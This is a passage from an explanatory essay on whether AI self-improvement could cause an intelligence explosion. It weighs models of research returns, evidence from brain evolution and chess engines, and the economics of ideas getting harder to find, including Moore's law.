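The difference between a ceiling and slowing growth is also one reason not to confuse r with k, the number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. A reaches a ceiling if k stays at 0.8 and every improvement raises A by 1 per cent, but it never does if r is 0.8. In the middle row of the table, where r is 0.5, the second year brings 74 per cent as many of these improvements as the first, and the tenth brings 92 per cent as many as the ninth. The ratio keeps rising towards 1, and the improvements never stop.

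When k is above 1, its effect on growth depends on whether each improvement raises A by a fixed amount or by a percentage. In a reactor with k at 1.2, each round has 20 per cent more neutrons than the last, so their number grows exponentially at a constant rate. If each AI improvement added a fixed amount to A, as each neutron adds one to the count, a k of 1.2 would also produce steady exponential growth, the same as an r of exactly 1. When r is above 1, the growth rate itself rises. A constant k above 1 has that effect only if each improvement is a percentage gain.

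### When AI does only part of the research

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition:

r × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

To see why, suppose algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 per cent. Its growth rate increases only if the rate of progress, dA/dt, rises by more than 1 per cent. The change in A itself contributes 1 − β per cent. More efficient algorithms also make AI more capable, which adds to research effort. Let m be the product of the two elasticities in the condition. Effort then rises by m per cent, which adds a further λ × m per cent to progress. The total exceeds 1 per cent if λ × m is greater than β, or equivalently if r × m is greater than 1.

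When AI does all the research and its work increases in proportion to efficiency, m is 1 and the condition is that r must exceed 1. When AI does less of the research, r has to be higher. If a laboratory divides its budget well, the elasticity of research effort to any one input equals that input's share of spending. So if AI workers account for 20 per cent of research spending and their work increases in proportion to efficiency, m is 0.2 and r would have to exceed 5. If their share rose to half, r would have to exceed 2.

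The condition leaves out money, which can strengthen the feedback. More capable AI earns more, and its developers can spend the revenue on chips and data that make the next system better. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the algorithmic loop, and acceleration requires their combined strength to exceed 1. For example, an algorithmic loop with a strength of 0.7 would be too weak alone, but another 0.4 from the economic loops could be enough. Growth in hardware would then be part of the feedback instead of an outside input. The larger economic loops would also be slower.

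Any of these elasticities can change. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the computing power needed for that step cuts the total from 100 to 75, halving it again cuts the total to 62.5, and further work can never bring the total below 50. At first, a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of the improved step raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After two halvings, the same gain raises it by only 0.2 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of self-sustaining acceleration that ends unless AI starts to speed up the other step as well. Some improvements also run out early. For example, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double.

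The elasticities can also rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability is likely to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks more closely at how AI adds to research effort. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the AI systems end up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same hardware has to cover more and more tasks and does less of each. In his model, growth accelerates in the long run only if the returns on both are above 1:

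- The return on efficiency is r × η, where η (eta) is the percentage rise in efficiency when AI technology advances by 1 per cent.
- The return on capability is r × μ / (1 − σ), where μ (mu) is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another.

Suppose r is 1, η is 1.2 and σ is 0.6. If μ is 0.5, the return on efficiency is 1.2 and the return on capability is 1.25, so growth accelerates. If μ is 0.3, the return on capability falls to 0.75 and growth eventually slows, however efficient the AI becomes. In this model, growth can accelerate even though people always keep some of the tasks, as long as their share shrinks fast enough.

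### Delays, losses and rising difficulty

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute anything. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite, as growth does in the chip model and in the standard equation when r is above 1.

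If no round of chip improvement can take less than a month, the doublings would take 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125 months, and then one month each. Growth would speed up and then settle into a very fast exponential. Even if rounds could keep getting shorter forever, they might not shrink quickly enough for A to become infinite in a finite time. Rounds of 1 year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many would fit into that time. But the total length of rounds of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on grows without limit, so A would still be finite on any given date, no matter how much each round added.

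Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI can redesign the software that organises its own work in seconds, but it would probably run out of useful changes quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI shortened generation times, continue for a while as a faster exponential and finally level off. The first phase would count as self-sustaining acceleration, but not as an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it. Growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months would clearly be acceleration, but it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued.

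Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines delays, losses and rising difficulty in one model. The gain is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Some of that gain never reaches the next system, for example because the AI's work fails an evaluation or a shortage of experiments holds it up. Burtsev multiplies the gain by the fraction that survives, then divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this ratio is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. When AI does all the research and nothing is lost, the ratio equals r.

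In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the gain is 3, half of it survives and difficulty rises at a rate of 2, so the ratio of surviving gain to difficulty rate starts at 0.75. As AI improves, more of the gain survives. A fifth of the way to the limit of current methods, 88 per cent survives and the difficulty rate is 2.5, so the ratio is about 1.06. Halfway there, almost all of the gain survives, but the difficulty rate has reached 4 and the ratio is back to about 0.75. Self-amplification therefore begins and ends even though the gain stays at 3 throughout. A new method that raised the limit could restart it.

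The delay doesn't affect whether the ratio exceeds 1, but it limits how fast the effects can grow. With a ratio of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, a small lead takes at least 1.9 years to double, even with unlimited staff and money.

Burtsev simulated several gains with a half-year delay. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across many kinds of task, halfway to the limit of current methods, and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way.

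| Gain | Highest ratio | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the pace in the top row so that AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with recent surveys of experts, and picked the gains to illustrate different outcomes, so these are not forecasts. With a gain of 0.5, the ratio never comes near 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner than it would with no feedback. The gain affects the later milestone far more than the earlier one because its effects have longer to build up.

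The same approach works for several laboratories. Suppose there are two, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain growth alone, but together they produce 1.1 further improvements for each one they make. Hanson expected information leaks to spread the benefits of AI progress. In Burtsev's model, leaks can also keep that progress going.

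### Is one number for intelligence too crude?

The standard equation adds all research effort into a single total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a better one. Vinge similarly doubted that running a dog's mind very fast would produce human insight.

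Ord points out that when AI does all the research, a rise in A gives the laboratory more AI labour but not cleverer AI, because A measures efficiency. He says "labour explosion" would be a more precise name for the result. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would when that gave better returns. But if Tadepalli is right that having more workers can't always make up for a lack of ability, even this lower bound may be too high.

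Measuring intelligence directly raises a different problem, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes grows tenfold each time, while the success rate rises only from 99 per cent to 99.9 and then 99.99. Ord warns that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. It could become infinite if an AI did every task of the kinds tested with perfect reliability, even if the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

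Cunningham and colleagues agree that nobody understands how intelligence turns into research progress, but they reply that their condition requires only the elasticities, which may be measurable without a theory of intelligence. The choice of scale also cancels out. If researchers replaced a capability score with its square, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency would raise the new score by twice as large a percentage, but each 1 per cent rise in the new score would add only half as much research effort, so the product of the two elasticities would be the same.

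This is a good answer to the problem of scale, at least for deciding whether AI progress is accelerating at a given time. It is less useful for predicting how long acceleration would last, since the elasticities can change, and Ord argues that no finite stretch of returns can show whether growth would eventually become infinite. A single capability score also does not show which abilities are improving. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms, which speeds up its own development, while its usefulness in the rest of the economy grows much more slowly. They have almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, the elasticity they consider hardest to measure.

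## What do brain evolution and chess programs show about returns to intelligence?

In 2013, AI systems contributed little to AI research, so Yudkowsky had to look elsewhere for evidence about the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He relied most on the evolution of the human brain, the only long-running process known to have improved general intelligence. Chess programs provide a shorter but much more exact record, because researchers can measure their computing power and how well they play.

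### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky's argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors for millions of years, and the way it worked hardly changed in that time.
2. The gains did not slow down. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans.
3. The gains did not need vastly more hardware either. The human cortex has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, not a hundred times.
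4. So better thinking did not become steeply harder to reach over that range.
5. An AI that improves itself should therefore take off, because its own growing ability would replace the steady pressure of selection.

One objection to step 2 is that the intervals depend on which fossils happen to have names. If most of the improvement came before *Homo erectus*, the returns did collapse. Yudkowsky replies that brain size plotted against time follows a straight line or curves slightly upwards, and that tools, campfires and throat shapes suggest the same.

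But time is a poor measure of effort. As human ancestors came to depend on their brains, they probably competed more through intelligence and less through strength or resistance to disease. Selection on brains would then have intensified, which could have hidden falling returns, just as a growing research budget can.

Yudkowsky argues from the mathematics of natural selection that the returns on improvements to the brain cannot have fallen steeply. A mutation that gives its carriers 3 per cent more surviving offspring has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a whole population, and in a population of 100,000 this takes about 768 generations. If the advantage were 0.3 per cent, the chance would be 0.6 per cent and the spread would take about 7,700 generations. So if each improvement to the brain had brought a far smaller benefit than the last, brain evolution would almost have stopped.

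However, this limit applies to gains in offspring, not gains in thinking. If our ancestors strongly preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer, tiny gains in thinking could have produced large gains in offspring. Yudkowsky accepts that any such preference would weaken his argument, because an AI gets no such benefit from being slightly cleverer.

Step 5 has a separate problem. A straight line means equal effort brings equal gains, so the difficulty parameter β in the standard equation is 1. If an AI's research effort then grows in proportion to its ability, and λ is also 1, the returns to research r are exactly 1 and growth is a steady exponential. For the growth rate to rise, the line has to curve upwards. Brain size did curve upwards, but Yudkowsky himself says that stronger selection could account for this. The exponential could still be very fast, because an AI would not have to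 wait hundreds of generations for each improvement.

### Bigger brains or better ones?

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from how their brains work, not from brain size. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human one, human brains should have evolved much faster than they did.

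The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had little value, a mutation that let a smaller brain do the same thinking would have led to smaller brains, because they use less energy. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky also concludes that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable.

Yudkowsky's size estimates are roughly right. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the human brain is three times as large as a great ape's, and the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex, compared with 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. If the whole cortex is three to four times as large, the prefrontal cortex is five to seven times as large, which fits his figure of six.

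The difference in neuron count is smaller. A human cortex has about 16 billion neurons on average, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates that a chimpanzee's has 8 billion. An African elephant has a larger brain than either but only 5.6 billion neurons in its cortex, so a larger brain doesn't always have more cortical neurons.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarises this view, in which human abilities might simply reflect the number of neurons. That would contradict Yudkowsky's claim about brain design, but it would not support the prediction that an AI will stop improving early. If twice as many cortical neurons account for most of the difference between chimpanzees and people,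 the returns to hardware were enormous.

Another possible explanation for the slow growth is that larger brains required a better food supply rather than a better design. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy limits the number of neurons in other primates, and that human ancestors may have overcome this limit.

Yet neuron count can hardly be the whole explanation. In one of the studies in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, people's counts of cortical neurons ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, and the lowest was below the estimate for chimpanzees. Counting methods differ and the chimpanzee figure is uncertain, but a person and a chimpanzee with similar counts would still have very different abilities.

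Comparisons between people don't reveal much about returns to brain size either. Brain size correlates at about 0.3 with measured IQ, but childhood nutrition could affect both. John von Neumann did not have a visibly enormous head. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so Yudkowsky infers that selection for brain size has not been strong in recent evolutionary history. He allows that the returns may have levelled off by then, either because more neurons added less to thinking or because better thinking added less to survival.

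### How much of the gap is culture?

Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but no human could have done it alone. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn. The more of the difference we attribute to accumulated knowledge, the less we can attribute to improvements in the brain.

This matters for AI because the gain from learning to accumulate knowledge may come only once. A species that already has language can't acquire it again, so a better brain might bring only modest further gains, even though the brain that first made language possible had a very large effect.

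Yudkowsky answers that communication would not have been enough without intelligence. He thinks chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also doubts that people have got most of the benefit of sharing knowledge, since they have to teach each skill again to every new person, whereas AI systems could copy it exactly. He asks why printing seems to have brought such large gains if speech or writing had already brought the main gain.

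However, the first small amount of sharing may matter most. A group whose members pass on 1 per cent of what they know can build on earlier discoveries instead of starting again every generation. Going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent might add less than going from nothing to 1 per cent.

Human history gives some support to the cultural explanation, since people went from farming to computers without better brains. But this doesn't show how much a better brain would have added. Brains, language and population all grew in the same lineage, and the fossil record has no other case where only one of them grew.

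### Evolution, engineers and luck

Even a perfect measurement of evolution's returns would not measure an engineer's returns. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless and natural selection can't plan ahead, but an engineer can imagine the finished design. Yudkowsky therefore treats the difficulty evolution faced as an upper limit on the difficulty for engineers, and expects them to find every stage easier.

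An upper limit does not determine the shape of the curve below it. Yudkowsky considers a case in which engineers need 80 years to build an AI with the abilities of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level. Both stages would be much faster than they were in evolution, but the second would no longer be the shorter one. He would be "astonished" by this, because the two species share most of their brain structures and he sees no reason for the last stage to be especially hard for engineers. His argument is reasonable if the engineers copy brains, but less convincing if they take another route, as the designers of chess programs did. Those programs surpassed human players without being able to do what *Homo erectus* did.

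Another difficulty is that only an intelligent species can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Intelligence may never evolve on most planets where life begins, so our own history could make a very unlikely process look easy.

Drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky explains the effect with locks. Suppose one lock takes from 0 to 200 hours to open and another from 0 to 20, with every time equally likely. About one person in 2,000 will open both, one after the other, within two hours. These people will have spent an average of 40 minutes on each lock, so no one could tell from their times that one was ten times harder.

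By the same reasoning, very unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligence should be spread fairly evenly over the billions of years of life on Earth, so one is unlikely to have occurred in the few million years since *Australopithecus*. Complex cells or early animals may therefore have been very hard to evolve and have appeared only by luck, but luck is a weak objection to an argument about the last few million years.

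### Why a million fast minds might still have to wait

An AI with more computing power could run a larger mind, a faster mind, or more copies of itself. Yudkowsky expects extra copies to help least, greater size or speed to help more, and better design to help most. He gives reasons for this order but no measurements.

Faster thinking is valuable because some discoveries have to come one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor before someone discovered electricity. Neurons fire only about 100 times a second, and Yudkowsky calculates that physics would allow thought at least a million times faster than ours. A mind running a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

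Experiments would not speed up as much as thinking. Suppose a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for results. A millionfold increase in thinking speed cuts the 90 days to about 8 seconds, but the project still takes 10 days. A million researchers thinking at that speed would wait just as long if each experiment depended on the one before.

Fields differ in how much of their research time is spent waiting. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers limit progress more than equipment does. But astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time, so doubling their thinking speed would do little to speed up their work. A sensible AI would invest in faster instruments wherever slow ones held it back, but it would have to wait for those too, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. Yudkowsky expects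 the total delay to look short from outside, though he has no data on how long it would be.

His main example of adding more minds is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World". More than 50,000 people took part over the internet, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Together they played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's *New report*, the post that announced his paper, gave one reason: a newcomer to a team of 5,000 will spend most of the time on moves that others have already considered, which is the duplication that λ measures.

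The game is weak evidence because, as Yudkowsky later learned, Kasparov was reading his opponents' discussions. It also provides little evidence about copies of an AI, because they could all have the skill of the best player, unlike the members of the World team.

### What chess programs gained from hardware and from ideas

A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. If each player always has ten options, there are 10,000 sequences of four moves and a million of six, so looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much computing power.

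Chess players' strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent of the available game points. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating about 242 points higher. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. This looks like good evidence for a fizzle, since ratings rose only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

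Yudkowsky contrasted this with the gains from better programs. He compared Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program running on an ordinary desktop computer. He put Deep Blue's chess rating at about 2,700 using 11.8 billion floating-point operations a second, and Rybka's at 3,202 using 2.4 billion.

Several of his figures need correcting or qualifying. He says Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second, while Thompson and colleagues give 200 million positions. In another passage, he also gives Rybka's computer a speed of 2.8 billion operations. More importantly, Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chess chips, and a count of floating-point operations is a poor measure of what they did. Rybka's rating also comes from a Swedish list based on games between computers, so it isn't strictly comparable with a rating from games against people.

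Even so, software accounts for more than a small share of the progress in computer chess. Counting Deep Blue's chess chips would make Rybka's hardware look even weaker by comparison. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) slowed down Stockfish 8, a much later program, and estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop computer.

The reverse test is to run an old program on a new computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) does this for two pairs of programs. The table shows how much of the rating difference disappeared when the older program ran on modern hardware.

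| Programs | Years apart | Difference in rating | Points gained from new hardware | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | about 8 | 379 | 189 | 50% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | about 25 | 1,215 | 274 | 23% |

Rebel had about 200 times as much computing power as in the 1990s, yet it drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, it should have gained about 560 points, twice its actual gain. One reason for the difference is that Thompson and colleagues mostly compared new programs on new computers with old programs on old ones. Programs and computers improved over the same decades, so the correlation with computing power includes some of the gains from better software. hippke also found that a given program gains less from each further increase in computing power, which is why hardware's share falls over longer periods.

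Some of the software gains might depend on the new hardware, if programmers design programs for larger computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes testing this in both directions, by giving the old program more computing power and the new one less. In hippke's tests of the two versions of Stockfish, the old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one, and the new one could match the old with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The similarity of these results suggests that adaptation mattered little over those eight years, although the second result rests on only ten games.

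Hardware therefore had steeply diminishing returns in chess, and new ideas repeatedly made up for them. But human programmers supplied the ideas, and the ratings don't show how much work each one took. To estimate r from chess, researchers also have to measure that work.

### The trouble with ratings

The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, used chess to challenge Good's argument. Chess programs' ratings had risen in a straight line for more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, a machine's rate of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence. Intelligence would then grow without limit but not explosively, roughly as time multiplied by the logarithm of time. Between year 10 and year 100 it would increase about 20-fold, compared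 with tenfold for linear growth.

Readers objected that a straight line in Elo can be an exponential on another scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that a scale based on the ratio between two players' ratings, rather than the difference that Elo uses, would predict exactly the same results. A lead of 242 Elo points means that the stronger player should win about four points for every one the opponent wins. On a scale of such odds, ten times as much computing power makes a program four times as strong, and a hundred times as much makes it 16 times as strong. Returns still diminish, but far less severely than a logarithm would imply.

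Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it to classify human players long before anyone used it to argue about AI. That is a good reason to use Elo for chess, but it doesn't measure the ability that matters for reinvestment, because a stronger chess program is no better at writing chess programs.

Thompson and colleagues measured progress in degrees, a less arbitrary unit than rating points, and found that ten times as much computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree. But forecast error can't fall below zero, so the improvements must eventually shrink. Chess has a limit too, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600, and expected progress to level off within a few years. By 2021 Stockfish 14 had a rating of 3,745 on one list, though rating lists differ too much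 for this to refute the estimate. Wherever the limit in chess is, it isn't evidence of a similar limit on AI research.

### Trends or causes?

The evidence from brain evolution and chess can support opposite conclusions, and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was partly about how to reason from such evidence. Hanson favoured the "outside view", predicting a new case from the results of similar past cases. Psychologists have found that people who plan a project in detail tend to be too optimistic about when they will finish, and that they predict better when they ask how long similar projects took.

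Hanson took the similar cases to be the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which sped up growth. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, he inferred that after the next such change the economy would double every week to month. He distrusted theories about the inner workings of future AI because it is "easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms". He wanted people to test new concepts on familiar subjects, where plenty of data could prove them wrong, before applying them to the distant future.

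Yudkowsky appealed to the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit this by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect it, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that past patterns are a poor guide once something changes their causes. By the same reasoning, the pace at which computer chips improve should change once much faster minds design them.

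Yudkowsky pointed out that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons. Kurzweil extended the trend in computer chips, Hanson used economic history, and someone else compared the idea with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. There is no agreed way to choose among these comparisons. But Yudkowsky conceded the other side's point that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and he could not quantify his own.

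The top chess ratings on the Swedish list rose so regularly that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump as large as ten years' normal progress, so extending the trend would have predicted ratings well for decades. But the trend could not have shown what would happen if hardware stopped improving. hippke's experiments help answer that, because they change one cause of progress and hold the other fixed. An AI that takes over its own research would also change the causes of progress, so the trend alone can't show what would happen next. A causal model could do better only with measurements of how much work each improvement took, which neither fossils nor chess ratings provide.

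## Do ideas get harder to find, and does that stop the process?

Economists have measured how much research each further improvement takes in several industries, and the amount has usually risen. Critics of the intelligence explosion expect the same in AI research. One critic, Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, still expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that their intelligence would then grow explosively. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies.

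### The easy discoveries come first

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People soon catch the careless fish near the surface, and every later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so each dollar bought only about half as much growth.

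These figures could make the problem look worse than it is. Stricter safety testing would also raise the cost of each new drug, even if good ideas were as common as before. But AI research, like other fields, probably has easy discoveries that will run out.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that research gets harder as scientists go deeper into a natural system, because they need more and more specialised knowledge. They called this the "complexity brake". A computer contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped each circuit of the brain separately, so the brain gets harder to understand as we learn more about it. Kling, who quotes the passage at length in *The Complexity Brake*, thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that a new theory sometimes makes a field simpler, as Newton's did.

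Allen was arguing against Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he thought developers could get the software for human-level AI by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake mainly affects the first approach. It is a weaker objection to systems that learn from data, because developers can build them without a full theory of the brain.

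Walsh applies the idea of diminishing returns to AI itself, observing that AI systems have often improved quickly at first and then become very hard to improve. If each gain were half the last, progress would level off, but Walsh doesn't present measurements showing that gains in AI research shrink that quickly. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that he had made similar arguments a year before Walsh. He had also considered the opposing evidence and leaned towards expecting a singularity.

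Thorstad argues that AI systems would also run out of easy discoveries, because running out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He finds "a sliver of truth" in the objection that AI systems might be better than people at making discoveries, since people struggle to learn everything already known in their field and machines don't.

He is probably right about the pond, but the total catch also depends on the number of boats. If every catch paid for more boats, the fleet could bring in fish faster and faster for a long time, even though each fish took more work to find.

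### What does steady progress cost?

Charles Jones, whose equation most models of AI progress use, worked with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb to measure how much more research progress now requires. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) compares rates of growth with the amount of research that produced them. If an industry keeps improving by 2 per cent a year but needs twice as many researchers to do it, its research productivity has halved.

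The economists estimate that research effort across the whole US economy has to double every 13 years just to keep output per person growing at a constant rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* quotes this estimate and says it "would seem to severely undercut" forecasts of explosive growth. For computer chips, the economists found that research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more labour and money into research.

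*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short online post, accepts the finding but points out that people have also become better at finding ideas and have put more total effort into it. Growth depends on how these increases in ability and effort compare with the rising difficulty. Growth has slowed over the last 50 years or so but has sped up over the long run of history, which suggests that our ability to find ideas has usually risen faster than the difficulty of finding them.

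Population growth contributed to that long acceleration. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that world population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. If it does, countries can't keep doubling their research effort by adding people. AI systems could serve as the extra researchers, and earlier research could increase their number. Cunningham and colleagues accept that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research, but for AI they also include the feedback from AI's own contribution to research.

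In principle, growth could accelerate even if ideas became much harder to find. Suppose machines could do every job, including building more machines, and their number doubled every two years without any new ideas. Output would grow exponentially. If research made each machine even slightly more productive, the next doubling would take less than two years. Growth could keep accelerating until the machines ran short of something they couldn't make, such as land or energy. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth include falling research productivity.

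### Computer chips, worked both ways

Moore's law is a good example of ideas getting harder to find. The same figures also show why this doesn't settle the argument.

The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years. That pace implies about 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistor counts, so the returns to research, r, were about 5. In continuously compounded terms, transistor counts grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by about 7 per cent.

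The table compares this with the whole US economy, assuming that output per person grows by 2 per cent a year.

| | US economy | Computer chips, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the technology, per year | 2% | 35% |
| Growth of research effort, per year | 5% | 7% |
| Time for research productivity to halve | 13 years | about 10 years |
| r | about 0.4 | about 5 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy, but r was more than ten times as high in chips because r also depends on how much the technology improved while research productivity was falling. When a technology does all its own research, progress accelerates if r is above 1, and r can be above or below 1 even when research productivity is falling.

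These figures imply that each doubling of transistor counts took about 14 per cent more research than the last, assuming parallel researchers never repeat one another's work. If the chips had done the research themselves, and twice as many transistors could do twice as much of it, each doubling would have needed 14 per cent more research but had twice the research capacity. After a first doubling of 24 months, the next three would have taken about 14, 8 and 4.5 months. If researchers repeated one another's work so often that λ was only 0.5, the doublings would still have accelerated, with the next three taking about 18, 14 and 10 months.

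Thorstad rightly warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. Research effort rose 14 per cent with each doubling of transistor counts, which compounded to an 18-fold rise over 21.5 doublings. But the improvements compound too, and transistor counts rose about three million-fold over the same period.

Thorstad also uses the 18-fold rise in research effort against Bostrom, who had suggested that recalcitrance, the work needed for one more unit of improvement, might have fallen under Moore's law. Bostrom's example assumed constant research effort, and Thorstad is right that effort rose steeply. He concludes that hardware gains became more recalcitrant. That is true of the work needed per doubling, but Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit. A doubling at the end of the period took 18 times as much research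 as one at the start but added about three million times as many transistors, so the work needed for each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 160,000.

Thorstad's better argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the number of transistors. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. In chess, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. If the ability to do research grows just as slowly, the imaginary chip researchers would not keep speeding up.

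To keep progress from slowing, each doubling of transistor counts would have to increase research effort by more than 14 per cent, because the next doubling is harder. Suppose each doubling adds the same amount of effort, taking it from 1 to 2, then to 3, and so on. The first doubling increases effort by 100 per cent, but the seventh, from 7 to 8, increases it by only about 14 per cent, and progress slows after that.

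We can't tell from the history of Moore's law which of these patterns is more realistic, because chips did not do the research. Engineers used faster computers as tools, but research effort grew mostly because companies spent more on it. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013, people could not use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Jones and his co-authors measured how much research an improvement takes, but whether reinvestment accelerates also depends on how much further research each improvement makes possible.

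Past returns may not last either. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the others think it already has. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy and risks overheating the chip. New factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. An r of 5 up to 2014 is therefore a poor guide to the next 40 years of chips, and it isn't an estimate for AI algorithms. It does show that ideas getting harder to find (a β above 0) doesn't by itself rule out accelerating growth.

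### How much does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

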